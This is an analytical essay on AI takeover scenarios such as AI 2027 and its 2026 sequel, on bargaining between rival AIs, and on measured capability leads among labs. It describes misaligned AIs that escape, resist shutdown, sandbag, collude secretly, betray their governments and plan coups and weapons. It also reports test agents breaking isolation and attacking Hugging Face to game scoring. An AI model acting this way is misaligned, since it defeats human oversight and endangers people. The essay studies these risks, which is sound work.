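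It isn't obvious why Agent-5 shares anything. At 200 times human speed, DeepCent-2's three-month lag amounts to 50 years of thinking. But DeepCent-2 has influence over China's weapons, and Agent-5 can wait. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that colonising space a few years late would forfeit only a sliver of the reachable universe, while a failed gamble could forfeit all of it. If Agent-5 had a 95% chance of winning a war and cared only about its expected share, it should accept any deal that gave it more than 95%. This explains the deal but suggests that DeepCent-2 would get very little. The scenario never gives DeepCent-2's share. It describes the final state of the Earth as Agent-4's utopia and leaves out the Chinese AI's wishes as unimportant.

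### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the links between Agent-4's copies. Researchers question them separately, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and the company loses its lead.

The United States regains the lead when the president merges the other American projects into OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's. By February 2028, the American AI is aligned and speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for the Chinese AI.

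In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts the latest American AI, Safer-4. It admits that it is misaligned and cares nothing for China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Safer-4's side is stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about what happens on Earth, so it will even let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for an extra few percent of space.

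Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty that seems to give both countries what they want. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider whether the Americans could reveal the betrayal to China by taking a lie detector test. They conclude that China would not trust an American detector, and that DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged a Chinese one. The Americans also have little reason to try, since the betrayal benefits them.

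The treaty gives people the Earth and most of space, but it doesn't determine which people get them. Poverty ends, and in 2030 a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years replaces the Chinese government. A committee of only ten to twenty people controls the American AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee might pass its power to Congress and eventually to the public, or might keep it indefinitely.

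### How Consensus-1 enforces the deal

Good assumed in 1962 that two national machines would simply decide to join together, and Colossus and Guardian do so with hardly any safeguards. The AIs in *AI 2027* don't trust each other at all, so they need a mechanism:

1. They design Consensus-1 together and make upholding the treaty its highest priority, above any later order or attempt to retrain it.
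2. They design chips that can run only Consensus-1.
3. Both countries replace their old chips in stages and at matching speeds, while international inspectors watch.
4. Once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a country that breaks the treaty has to fight its own machines as well as its rival's.

Consensus-1 will search for hidden data centres, and a small one that it misses can't match the machines that enforce the treaty, so neither side has to find all of them.

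The mechanism also gives some protection before all the chips are replaced. Suppose two equal sides have each replaced 30% of their chips. A side that breaks the treaty controls the other 70% of its own chips, or 35% of the total, and faces the remaining 65%. An unequal contest is harder to stabilise. In the next example, the leader starts with 75% of all chips, and power is proportional to chips. The right-hand column differs only in that the leader keeps improving its old machines, which double in effectiveness each time it replaces a third of its chips.

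| Chips replaced on each side | Leader's share of power if it breaks the treaty | The same, if its old machines keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| One third | 50% | 67% |
| Two thirds | 25% | 57% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

A leader whose AI isn't improving has less to gain from cheating as time passes, so if it preferred the deal at the start, it should still prefer it later. But a leader whose AI keeps improving could still win after two thirds of its chips have been replaced. The treaty therefore needs to limit AI progress during the months of replacement. Otherwise the weaker side faces the usual commitment problem, because it can't be sure the leader will keep to the deal.

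Kokotajlo and colleagues do not endorse either ending as a plan. They compare guessing the strategy of an AI cleverer than any human to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland say its dates are close to the authors' most likely case but earlier than their median forecasts. They also found the slowdown ending harder to write, because they were steering towards a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The slowdown ending is therefore weaker evidence than the race ending about what would happen by default.

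### Three American companies and two misaligned AIs

Gatlen, who wrote a long response to *AI 2027*, thought it left out most of the contestants. OpenBrain's American rivals start three to nine months behind and soon stop mattering. Alexander argued that this happens because a fast takeoff turns a small lag into a large gap in capability. Gatlen asked why the same effect did not eliminate DeepCent. DeepCent's theft of one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027 is a partial explanation, but American rivals could also hire OpenBrain's staff and learn from the models it releases.

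*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, revises AI 2027 by giving OpenBrain two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, and by having Agent-4 resist being shut down. In the original's slowdown ending, Agent-4 accepted shutdown meekly, which Kokotajlo calls a flaw.

Competition has mixed effects in this version. It pushes companies to sell powerful AI early, and a NeuroMorph model causes four deaths in a hospital. The deaths alarm the public and the government, who then react more strongly when evidence against Agent-4 leaks. NeuroMorph then merges with Elaris, whose slower and more careful work has produced an aligned AI, Elara-3. Having three companies raises both the chance that at least one succeeds at alignment and the chance that at least one fails. The scenario's author admits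 to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it allows Chinese spies to steal a copy. The Chinese AI, Deep-1, is misaligned too. Agent-4 offers it better algorithms, and Deep-1 can provide chips and the trust of Chinese officials. Each would betray the other if it could take power alone, but neither can. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 soon becomes the much more capable Deep-2.

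The United States shuts Agent-4 down, but copies survive abroad. Agent-4 then offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen accept. The two AIs gain influence over conventional weapons through these governments and through Deep-2's position in China. Agent-4 also works on biological weapons.

Agent-4 loses its lead when it escapes. It was the most capable AI in the world in September, but Elara-3 now has most of OpenBrain's chips and is improving faster. In November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at 10%, and they expect that chance to disappear as Elara-3 improves. In December, Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and the United States responds with restraint. The two AIs give up on provoking a world war and offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave the Earth alone in return for 75% of space, with 50% going to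 Deep-2 and 25% to Agent-4. Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets a larger share than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and a stronger country behind it.

### Is a 10% chance worth 75% of space?

If both sides valued space in proportion to its size, this split would make no sense. The American side would expect to win 90% of space by fighting, so accepting 25% would be better only if the war destroyed more than about 72% of whatever the winner took, and a war on Earth would hardly damage other galaxies.

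The AI Futures Project attributes the split to what each side fears. Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. It is also as risk-averse as the people it represents, who would rather have a small part of the universe for certain than risk losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are closer to risk-neutral. If they wait, the United States will overtake them and they will get nothing, so they find a 10% chance of the whole universe attractive.

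Ordinary caution would not lead to such a lopsided split. If Elara-3 valued space by its square root, a 90% chance of getting all of it would be worth the same as a guaranteed 81%, so Elara-3 would give up at most 19% to avoid the risk. To prefer a guaranteed 25%, it would have to value space by roughly its thirteenth root, which makes a quarter of the universe worth about 90% as much as the whole.

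The split is easier to understand if most of what people value is on Earth. Suppose that a safe Earth is worth 90 points to them and all of space another 10, that a takeover leaves them with nothing, and that the expected deaths and damage from a war cost 4 points. With a 90% chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 4 = 86 points, while a deal that kept Earth safe but gave people no space would be worth 90. Agent-4 and Deep-2 want only space, and they would expect to win a tenth of it by fighting. The bargaining range therefore runs from 10% of space for the misaligned AIs to all of it.

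The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, picks one point in this range. If people get a share *s* of space, the product is

$$(90 + 10s - 86)\,(1 - s - 0.1),$$

which is largest when *s* = 0.25, exactly as in the story. These numbers are chosen to fit, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the war cost no points, people would get 45% of space, and if it cost 9 points or more they would get none. But the example shows that a weak side can obtain most of what is on the table if it wants something that the strong side cares little about, and the strong side has more to lose.

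The terms are still hard to defend. Much of the AIs' 10% chance depended on turning people against each other, and they make their offer just after American restraint has made that less likely. That should have lowered their chance, and so what they could demand.

Elara-3 could also have tried to split the alliance. If neither AI could take over without the other, Elara-3 could have offered Agent-4 30% of space to change sides, leaving 70% for people. Deep-2 would have known this and might have made a separate offer first. Agent-4 and Deep-2 began as an interdependent organisation inside DeepCent, but that bond weakened when China stopped running Agent-4 in October.

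Finally, the split doesn't match the one in the slowdown ending. DeepCent-2 also cared little about the Earth and faced an AI that served cautious humans, and it helped direct a growing robot army, but it got only a minority of space. Either DeepCent-2 bargained badly or Agent-4 and Deep-2 bargained extremely well.

### Whether the deal rewards threats

Agent-4 and Deep-2 gather weapons partly to seize power and partly to strengthen their position if they have to settle, and in the story this works. An AI that expected people to settle on such terms would have more reason to escape and arm itself. The settlement gives more to an AI that has become more dangerous, unlike Alexander's earlier idea of an amnesty, which would reward an AI for giving itself up before it becomes dangerous.

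Only part of the payment rewards the threat, however. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would gain from attacking even if nobody paid them to stop, since their power is about to decline and peace without a deal offers them nothing. They estimate that an attack is worth 10% of space, so a deal giving them 10% would only match what they could expect from fighting. The other 65 percentage points of the payment come from people's fear of war and extinction.

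Yudkowsky proposes defending against unfair demands by refusing them often enough that making them brings no advantage. Suppose Elara-3 thinks that 20% would be generous. If it refuses the demand for 75%, the misaligned AIs fight and get 10% on average. Elara-3 would have to refuse about 85% of the time to bring their average result down to 20%. With a 10% chance of takeover in each war, that policy would carry an 8.5% risk of losing everything, and people would also die in the wars they won. The policy might deter an AI that knew of it before arming itself, but it is a terrible choice once the weapons exist.

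### Waiting for Consensus-1

Producing enough chips for Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new AI. They also use mass surveillance to look for secret laboratories. Later, tamper-resistant devices that show inspectors what each computer is doing replace the crudest measures, and the data centres gradually reopen. The ban on AI research, which limits progress as the treaty requires, stays until Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. The early shutdown does great economic damage.

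Governments hope to keep undeclared computing power below 5% of the total. In *AI 2027*, a cluster with 5% of the computing power does research about 5% as fast as the full supply did. If the full supply had made research 50 times as fast as people could, a cheater with 5% would still make two and a half years of human-speed progress in a year while everyone else made none. That might be enough to upset a balance between rivals who had been months apart.

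The AI Futures Project concedes that the treaty could collapse at any time, in which case the misaligned AIs would attempt a takeover and a world war would follow. The story follows the branch in which the treaty holds, largely because that was easier to model. Consensus-1 works as intended. Elara-3 then helps to overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, whose own AI advisers had betrayed them, and humanity permanently loses three quarters of space.

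### Objections to treaties between AIs

Gatlen doubts that AIs could build a joint successor. An AI's values are spread through its whole network, so nobody may be able to extract them and put them into another system. He gives about a 90% chance that doing this accurately for Agent-5 would take more than a year, but stresses that his figures are intuitions. For the same reason, Agent-4 might hesitate even to build Agent-5, and might secretly underperform to delay its replacement.

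Unequal capability between the AIs makes the problem worse. If Agent-5 is far more capable than DeepCent-2, it could hide a trick in Consensus-1 that DeepCent-2 would miss. Gatlen compares this to buying a used car from someone who knows its faults. If DeepCent-2 thinks there is a 50% chance that Agent-5 is cheating, a promised 20% of the future is worth only 10% to it. It may then ask for a larger share than Agent-5 will give, even if Agent-5 is honest.

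Gatlen proposes a lottery instead. Suppose a war has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control. The two could agree to delete Agent-5 with probability 20% and DeepCent-2 with probability 80%. Each would double its chance of ruling without having to combine its values with the other's. As Powell found with states, the hard part is making the loser accept the result. Gatlen admits he doesn't know how either AI could be sure of the other's deletion without gaining the power to delete it early, and no stronger third party exists to run the draw.

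His objection applies most strongly to the race ending, where Consensus-1 has to inherit the goals of the AIs that created it. In the slowdown ending and the 2026 scenario, the guardian only has to enforce a division of property, which it can do without sharing either side's values. But the AIs must still give it the goal of enforcing that division and ensure that it keeps this goal for as long as there is anything to divide. The AIs in the 2026 scenario are fairly sure, but not certain, that they have managed this.

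One reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to prove their strength to Elara-3 while keeping their weapons secret. The United States could destroy any weapons they revealed, so this is an example of Fearon's problem of private information. The AIs could demonstrate a weapon they can spare or, as in the story, rely on what Elara-3 already suspects. Neither would easily justify a demand for three quarters of space.

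The same reader asked why other countries would sign. These countries don't know about Consensus-1's secret task and might wonder why the United States is giving up its advantage. Those using Agent-4 have been demanding that the United States stop, so they may be pleased to get what they asked for. Only states with enough computing power to upset the balance need to sign. But a government that suspected its AI adviser of devising both the problem and the solution would have good reason to refuse, and the treaty would fail if that government was China's.

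Kokotajlo finds the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, though he sees similar things in the tabletop exercises his group runs. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have started. The author tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but found problems with both. He was surprised that his ending came so close to the slowdown ending, and couldn't tell whether this reflected "some genuinely interesting feature of reality" or a lack of imagination. Because he took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, the two scenarios are not independent evidence that rivals would settle this way.

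### A story with no one to bargain with

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, tells a story with a single winner. A fictional company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on 200,000 chips to solve difficult mathematical problems. Sable works out that it could pursue its own goals better without its owners, and copies of it later escape. It isn't yet clever enough to defeat humanity openly, so it hides while it gathers money, computers and human helpers. It then causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI for medical treatment and on robots for labour. Sable later becomes superintelligent, and everyone dies.

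Sable never has to divide anything with an equal, but another laboratory might build an AI that it could not defeat. It has to win before that happens, so it has a reason to hurry, as Branwen's escaped AI does. The pandemic helps because chips that people use to look for cures are not available for training a competitor.

The story depends on Galvanic's breakthrough going unmatched long enough for Sable to win. If a competitor used the same method a month later, a second Sable might emerge before then. The two could fight, or they could reach a settlement like the one between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. Neither would care about people, so a rival would probably affect the course of the story more than its ending. An aligned rival with real power would be different, because it could bargain for humans as Elara-3 does.

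### Making the treaty before the AIs can

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China offers a pause and the American president refuses. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), the two governments agree, and their decisive action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this scenario as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

In *AI 2040*, the two countries resolve their race with a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement, and they make their AI research unusually open to each other. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they spend the next decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, while keeping the arrangement reversible. Even with this slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

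Consensus-1 enforces treaties that AIs have written and whose terms most governments misunderstand. In *AI 2040*, people make the agreement while they can still check what they are signing. No misaligned superintelligence has weapons to trade for a share of space, so humanity doesn't have to make such a deal. But the danger is also less visible at that stage, and each government has to give up a race it may think it can win.

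In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described the choice that American presidential candidates face in the scenario. They can race through the intelligence explosion ahead of China, with or without slowing down a little for safety, or they can make a deal. He listed the dangers of racing, beginning with loss of control of the AI, then the concentration of power and a third world war. Katzke and Futerman had warned of much the same three dangers.

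Kokotajlo already regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks that serious American regulation should come first, because a country that already applies good rules at home is more likely to get a foreign agreement. Opponents of regulation often argue instead that the United States can't restrict its companies until China does the same. Kokotajlo was encouraged when 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition for governments to have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly supported it. Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI development have criticised the plan and reject its premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

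The plan doesn't need that premise, since a moderate risk of losing control might be enough to justify a delay. But each country must be confident that the other isn't secretly racing. Allowing some AI work to continue may help. Suppose one country hides 100,000 chips. If the two countries openly operate 20 million others under inspection, the hidden chips are only 0.5% of the total, and the legal projects could respond quickly if they discovered the cheating. If the treaty had required everyone to destroy their chips, the same 100,000 might power the largest AI project in the world.

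## Measured leads and observed cooperation among AI agents, 2025–2026

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese project trails the American one by two to three months. Real developers were at least as close in 2026, judging by public tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scale is arbitrary and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

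### How long a leader lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead up to June 2026. Epoch AI found that these 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none for as long as 100 days. Any higher score counts as a change of leader, even if the difference is well within the margin of error, so some models actually led for slightly longer.

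The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having changed hands 17 times. That is true of models but not of companies, because OpenAI often overtook itself. Of the 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. The release dates that Epoch AI lists for them give these reigns by company:

| Company on top | From | Until | Days |
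|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2024 | March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | March 2025 | April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | June 2026 | 180 |

OpenAI led for 94% of that time, although its rivals were never far behind. The lead then changed more often. Anthropic took it in June 2026, OpenAI took it back in September, and Anthropic had it again in November.

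The November change may be larger than the others. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), while September's best model had scored 166. Eight points is about seven months of progress at the usual rate. But Epoch AI had just changed its statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so the two scores may not be comparable. Competitors also responded quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of each other.

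### Turning points into weeks

In September 2026, Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. The best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI. The gap between the two models was therefore worth

$$\frac{2\ \text{points}}{15\ \text{points per year}} \times 52\ \text{weeks} \approx 7\ \text{weeks}.$$

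This matches the median reign by coincidence. At the pre-April 2024 pace of about 8 points a year, the same gap would have equaled 13 weeks of progress.

The seven-week figure is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a leading model typically extends about three points either side of its score, and three points correspond to more than ten weeks. Which model ranks higher depends on the task. Astra set a record in mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. If a company's main aim is to automate AI research, the software engineering result may matter more.

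A reign, a gap on the index and a strategic lead measure different things. A reign ends when any better model appears, even one from the same company, so its length partly reflects how often companies release models. A gap on the index is a difference in average test results. A strategic lead is the time a rival needs to develop whatever ability decides the contest, such as breaking into a protected network or defending one.

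A lead of a few points on the index may mean only a small difference in capability. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On that basis, a model with a 2-point lead can handle tasks about 1.3 times as long. If capability doubled every month, a model seven weeks ahead would be about 3 times as capable.

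The model with the highest score isn't always the most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, found in *AI #197* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than OpenAI's earlier models but less useful in many ways. He mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5, which was not Anthropic's strongest model.

A country can also be close in models and far behind in hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Annual additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If China's total grew at that rate, it would take a little over two years to reach the present American level, whereas its best models are much less than two years behind. China would have AI similar to America's but could run far fewer copies, which matters if the two countries compete using many AIs as researchers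 or hackers.

### The models behind the leaders

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained network, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. Epoch AI estimated that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models lagged behind the best closed models by four months on average, up from three months in the period to October 2025.

The estimate favors the follower. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. If an open-weight model has to match the leader's actual score, the lag grows to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or more than six months of progress at 15 points a year. There is evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, so even six months may understate the lag.

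In some skills, open-weight models lag by more than the headline figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags of 6 to 7 months in hacking and related skills, and of about 7 months in a test of whether AI could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025.

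The gap was smaller on an index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. In July 2026, the top three models on that index came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and were within three points of each other. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's model was about five points behind the leader, at roughly the score OpenAI had passed four months earlier.

A model that is six months behind can still do damage. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, the published code for Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model identified the flaw behind each fix and built working attacks for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. In the 2023 model of attack, defence and lag, a leader is safe once it finishes its defence, but a browser with hundreds of millions of users is not safe until they have installed the fix.

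### Models that the public can't use

These comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, but access to the strongest models is increasingly restricted. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on hacking and biology, only to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

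Other models are not for sale. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model took three days to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open for 18 years.

A delay in release can reverse the apparent order of two companies. Suppose both improve by 14 points a year, but the first releases each model immediately and the second holds each one back for four months. If the second company's public model is 2 points behind, the company will appear to trail by seven weeks. But its private model is 4.7 points better than its public one, so it is about ten weeks ahead.

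Secrecy may also help a leader stay ahead, because competitors can learn from a model they can query. Restricted sales, in which the company chooses its customers, are a compromise between hoarding, as in Kokotajlo's model, and selling to everyone.

Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time in November 2026 and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Publishing it would let outsiders see a sudden jump in a company's private progress without revealing how the company achieved it. Governments that want to slow a race need this kind of information. But publishing it would also reduce the uncertainty that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hoped would discourage an attack.

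### Whether the leads will grow

Leads of a few weeks could become much longer if each company's AI speeds up that company's research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. The figure depends partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models. However, the company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

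Those two findings are compatible. If 26% of the work now took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double its speed, the company would have to make half of the work instantaneous. The remaining work would increasingly limit further gains, especially if it consisted of waiting for chips to finish experiments.

In November, Linford reported evaluators' finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled. If the evaluators are right, the September finding is already out of date. But a newsletter's one-line summary is weak evidence for such an important change, and it doesn't show whether the faster pace will last.

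OpenAI's researchers are also using AI much more. The value of their use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month, according to Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI. One measure of output rose more slowly. Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa, also of Epoch AI, estimated how often contributors to the software behind Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed a piece of work that would have taken very great effort. Contributors did so on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

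Little of this was visible in the results by the summer of 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's index had risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first "reasoning" models of September 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, almost exactly on that line. Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the line, but one model is not enough to establish that the trend had changed.

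Even a real acceleration might not lengthen the leads. If a leader is 2 points ahead and every company improves by 14 points a year, its lead is about seven weeks. If all the companies double their pace, the lead falls to less than four weeks, which is the effect Kokotajlo overlooked in 2019. If only the leader doubles its pace, it is 9 points ahead after six months, and its rival needs nearly eight more months to reach the score the leader has at that point. Evidence that AI speeds up research in general is therefore not enough to show whether leads will grow. That depends on how much more AI helps the leader than everyone else, and no company has published such a comparison. So far the leading companies all seem to be automating their research at the same time.

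### Millidge's case against lock-in

Many arguments for racing are based on the assumption that whoever reaches AGI first will keep its advantage forever. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge argues that this is unlikely in a close race, because the leader's capability would have to double in much less time than its lead over the next project. People who expected an AI to improve itself within seconds or hours assumed that it would think at the speed of a computer chip. Current AIs think millions of times more slowly than that, and training a successor takes three to six months. A company with a seven-week lead would complete between a quarter and a half of that training before its rival caught up.

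Millidge also suspects that self-improvement has diminishing returns. Each further gain from a larger training run requires doubling the resources, and algorithms have improved at a steady rate only while the field has grown rapidly. More chips and power stations take months or years to build, however clever the AI is. He adds that without diminishing returns, exponential growth would let the leader pull far ahead. This is only partly true, because steady compounding widens the absolute gap but leaves the leader's proportional advantage unchanged, as with the two savers at 5% interest.

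The leading AI also has to turn its superior intelligence into power before a rival arrives. Millidge thinks the quickest way would be a cyberattack on the other laboratories, perhaps by inserting small, undetected errors that spoil a competitor's training. A biological attack might take weeks or months to prepare. Winning elections or buying up all the chips would probably take too long.

If the leader fails to win in that time, Millidge expects the others to unite against it. He compares this with strategy games such as *Civilization*, where human players see the danger and form alliances against whoever is ahead. A person playing only against the computer usually becomes unstoppable, because the computer's players don't form such alliances. A leader 1.3 times as powerful as each of four rivals has only about a quarter of the total power, and would lose to the four together.

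The best reply to Millidge is that his argument depends on the present length of the cycle. He acknowledges that an AI might learn new skills as it works, or improve the software around its network, without anyone training a successor. Suppose that a cycle of this kind takes a week and makes the AI 30% more capable, and that its four rivals follow the same path seven weeks behind. The leader is then more than 6 times as capable as each rival and, if power is proportional to capability, more powerful than all four combined. This would not require leads longer than those measured in 2026.

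The coalition would also have to form in time. European states had years to notice a growing threat and negotiate an alliance, and they could count each other's regiments. If laboratories hide their best models, rivals might learn of the leader's breakthrough only when the leader attacks. Millidge partly answers this by suggesting that AIs might negotiate far faster than diplomats. Faster negotiation would make the weaker AIs safer, but not necessarily people, whom the coalition would have no particular reason to include.

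Two of Millidge's other points complicate any preference between one winner and several. Better security protects the world from a misaligned AI, but it also protects a misaligned AI's project from an aligned rival that wants to stop it. Even if several AIs share the Earth, one that could keep the others from launching spacecraft might end up with nearly everything beyond it. It would have to keep this up for thousands or perhaps millions of years, until its colonies were too well established to dislodge. Millidge holds all these views loosely and calls confident prediction on the subject foolhardy.

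### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Coalitions among AIs were hypothetical until recently. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

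METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. They were not trying to seize power, and they could cooperate without a shared plan for the future because each had been given a test to pass and information about the scoring was useful to all of them.

The break-in was less surprising than the cooperation. Barry wrote in July that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. Those benchmarks mostly test models working alone, so they give little indication of what a thousand copies will do if they find a way to communicate.

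Large groups of agents are hard to isolate from one another. If each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1% chance of looking for a way to contact the others, on average about 12 will look, and at least one almost certainly will. One success may be enough if it leaves a channel that the rest can use. Cutting the links between copies, as researchers do to catch Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, works only if the copies can't restore them.

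All of these agents came from one developer and had similar training and the same task, so they had nothing to divide among themselves and little reason to fear betrayal. The incident fits Alexander's suggestion that copies of one company's model would form a natural faction, but it only weakly supports it, because agents with quite different long-term goals might also have shared tips about a test. It is also unclear how united the agents were. About 500 of those on the board did not join the attack, which would suggest disunity if they refused but not if they were busy elsewhere.

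For the secret deals in *AI 2027* to work, an American and a Chinese AI have to find each other, recognise that their goals differ, agree on a division and trust each other to keep to it. The agents in July managed only the first step, and only with agents of their own kind.

### Games between models from different companies

Experiments that mix models from different developers are far more artificial. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, alongside simple programmed strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Strategies that scored well became more common in the next generation. The researchers also varied the chance that each round would be the last.

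That chance matters because a player benefits from cooperating only if the opponent can reward it in later rounds. Suppose a player gets 3 points a round when both cooperate, 1 when both defect, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Against an opponent that responds to a betrayal by defecting in every later round, betrayal gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each of those rounds. Betrayal is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of another round is below 50%.

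Google's models exploited opponents that cooperated too readily and punished those that defected. OpenAI's models cooperated a great deal and did very badly against hostile opponents as a result. Anthropic's models were the most likely of the three to restore cooperation after a betrayal. The reasons the models gave for nearly 32,000 decisions often referred to how long the game would last and what kind of opponent they faced.

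These differences count a little against Hubinger's expectation that AIs from separate projects will be much alike. They are weaker evidence about whether AIs would conspire, because the models couldn't talk to each other, inspect each other's code or merge, and cooperation in the game harmed nobody outside it. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, and a company can change how its models behave from one version to the next.

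The last-round effect is the part most likely to carry over. Two AIs that expect to deal with each other for centuries have a strong reason to keep their promises. If one expects to be far ahead in seven weeks, it is close to its last round with an equal, and its rival can work that out too.
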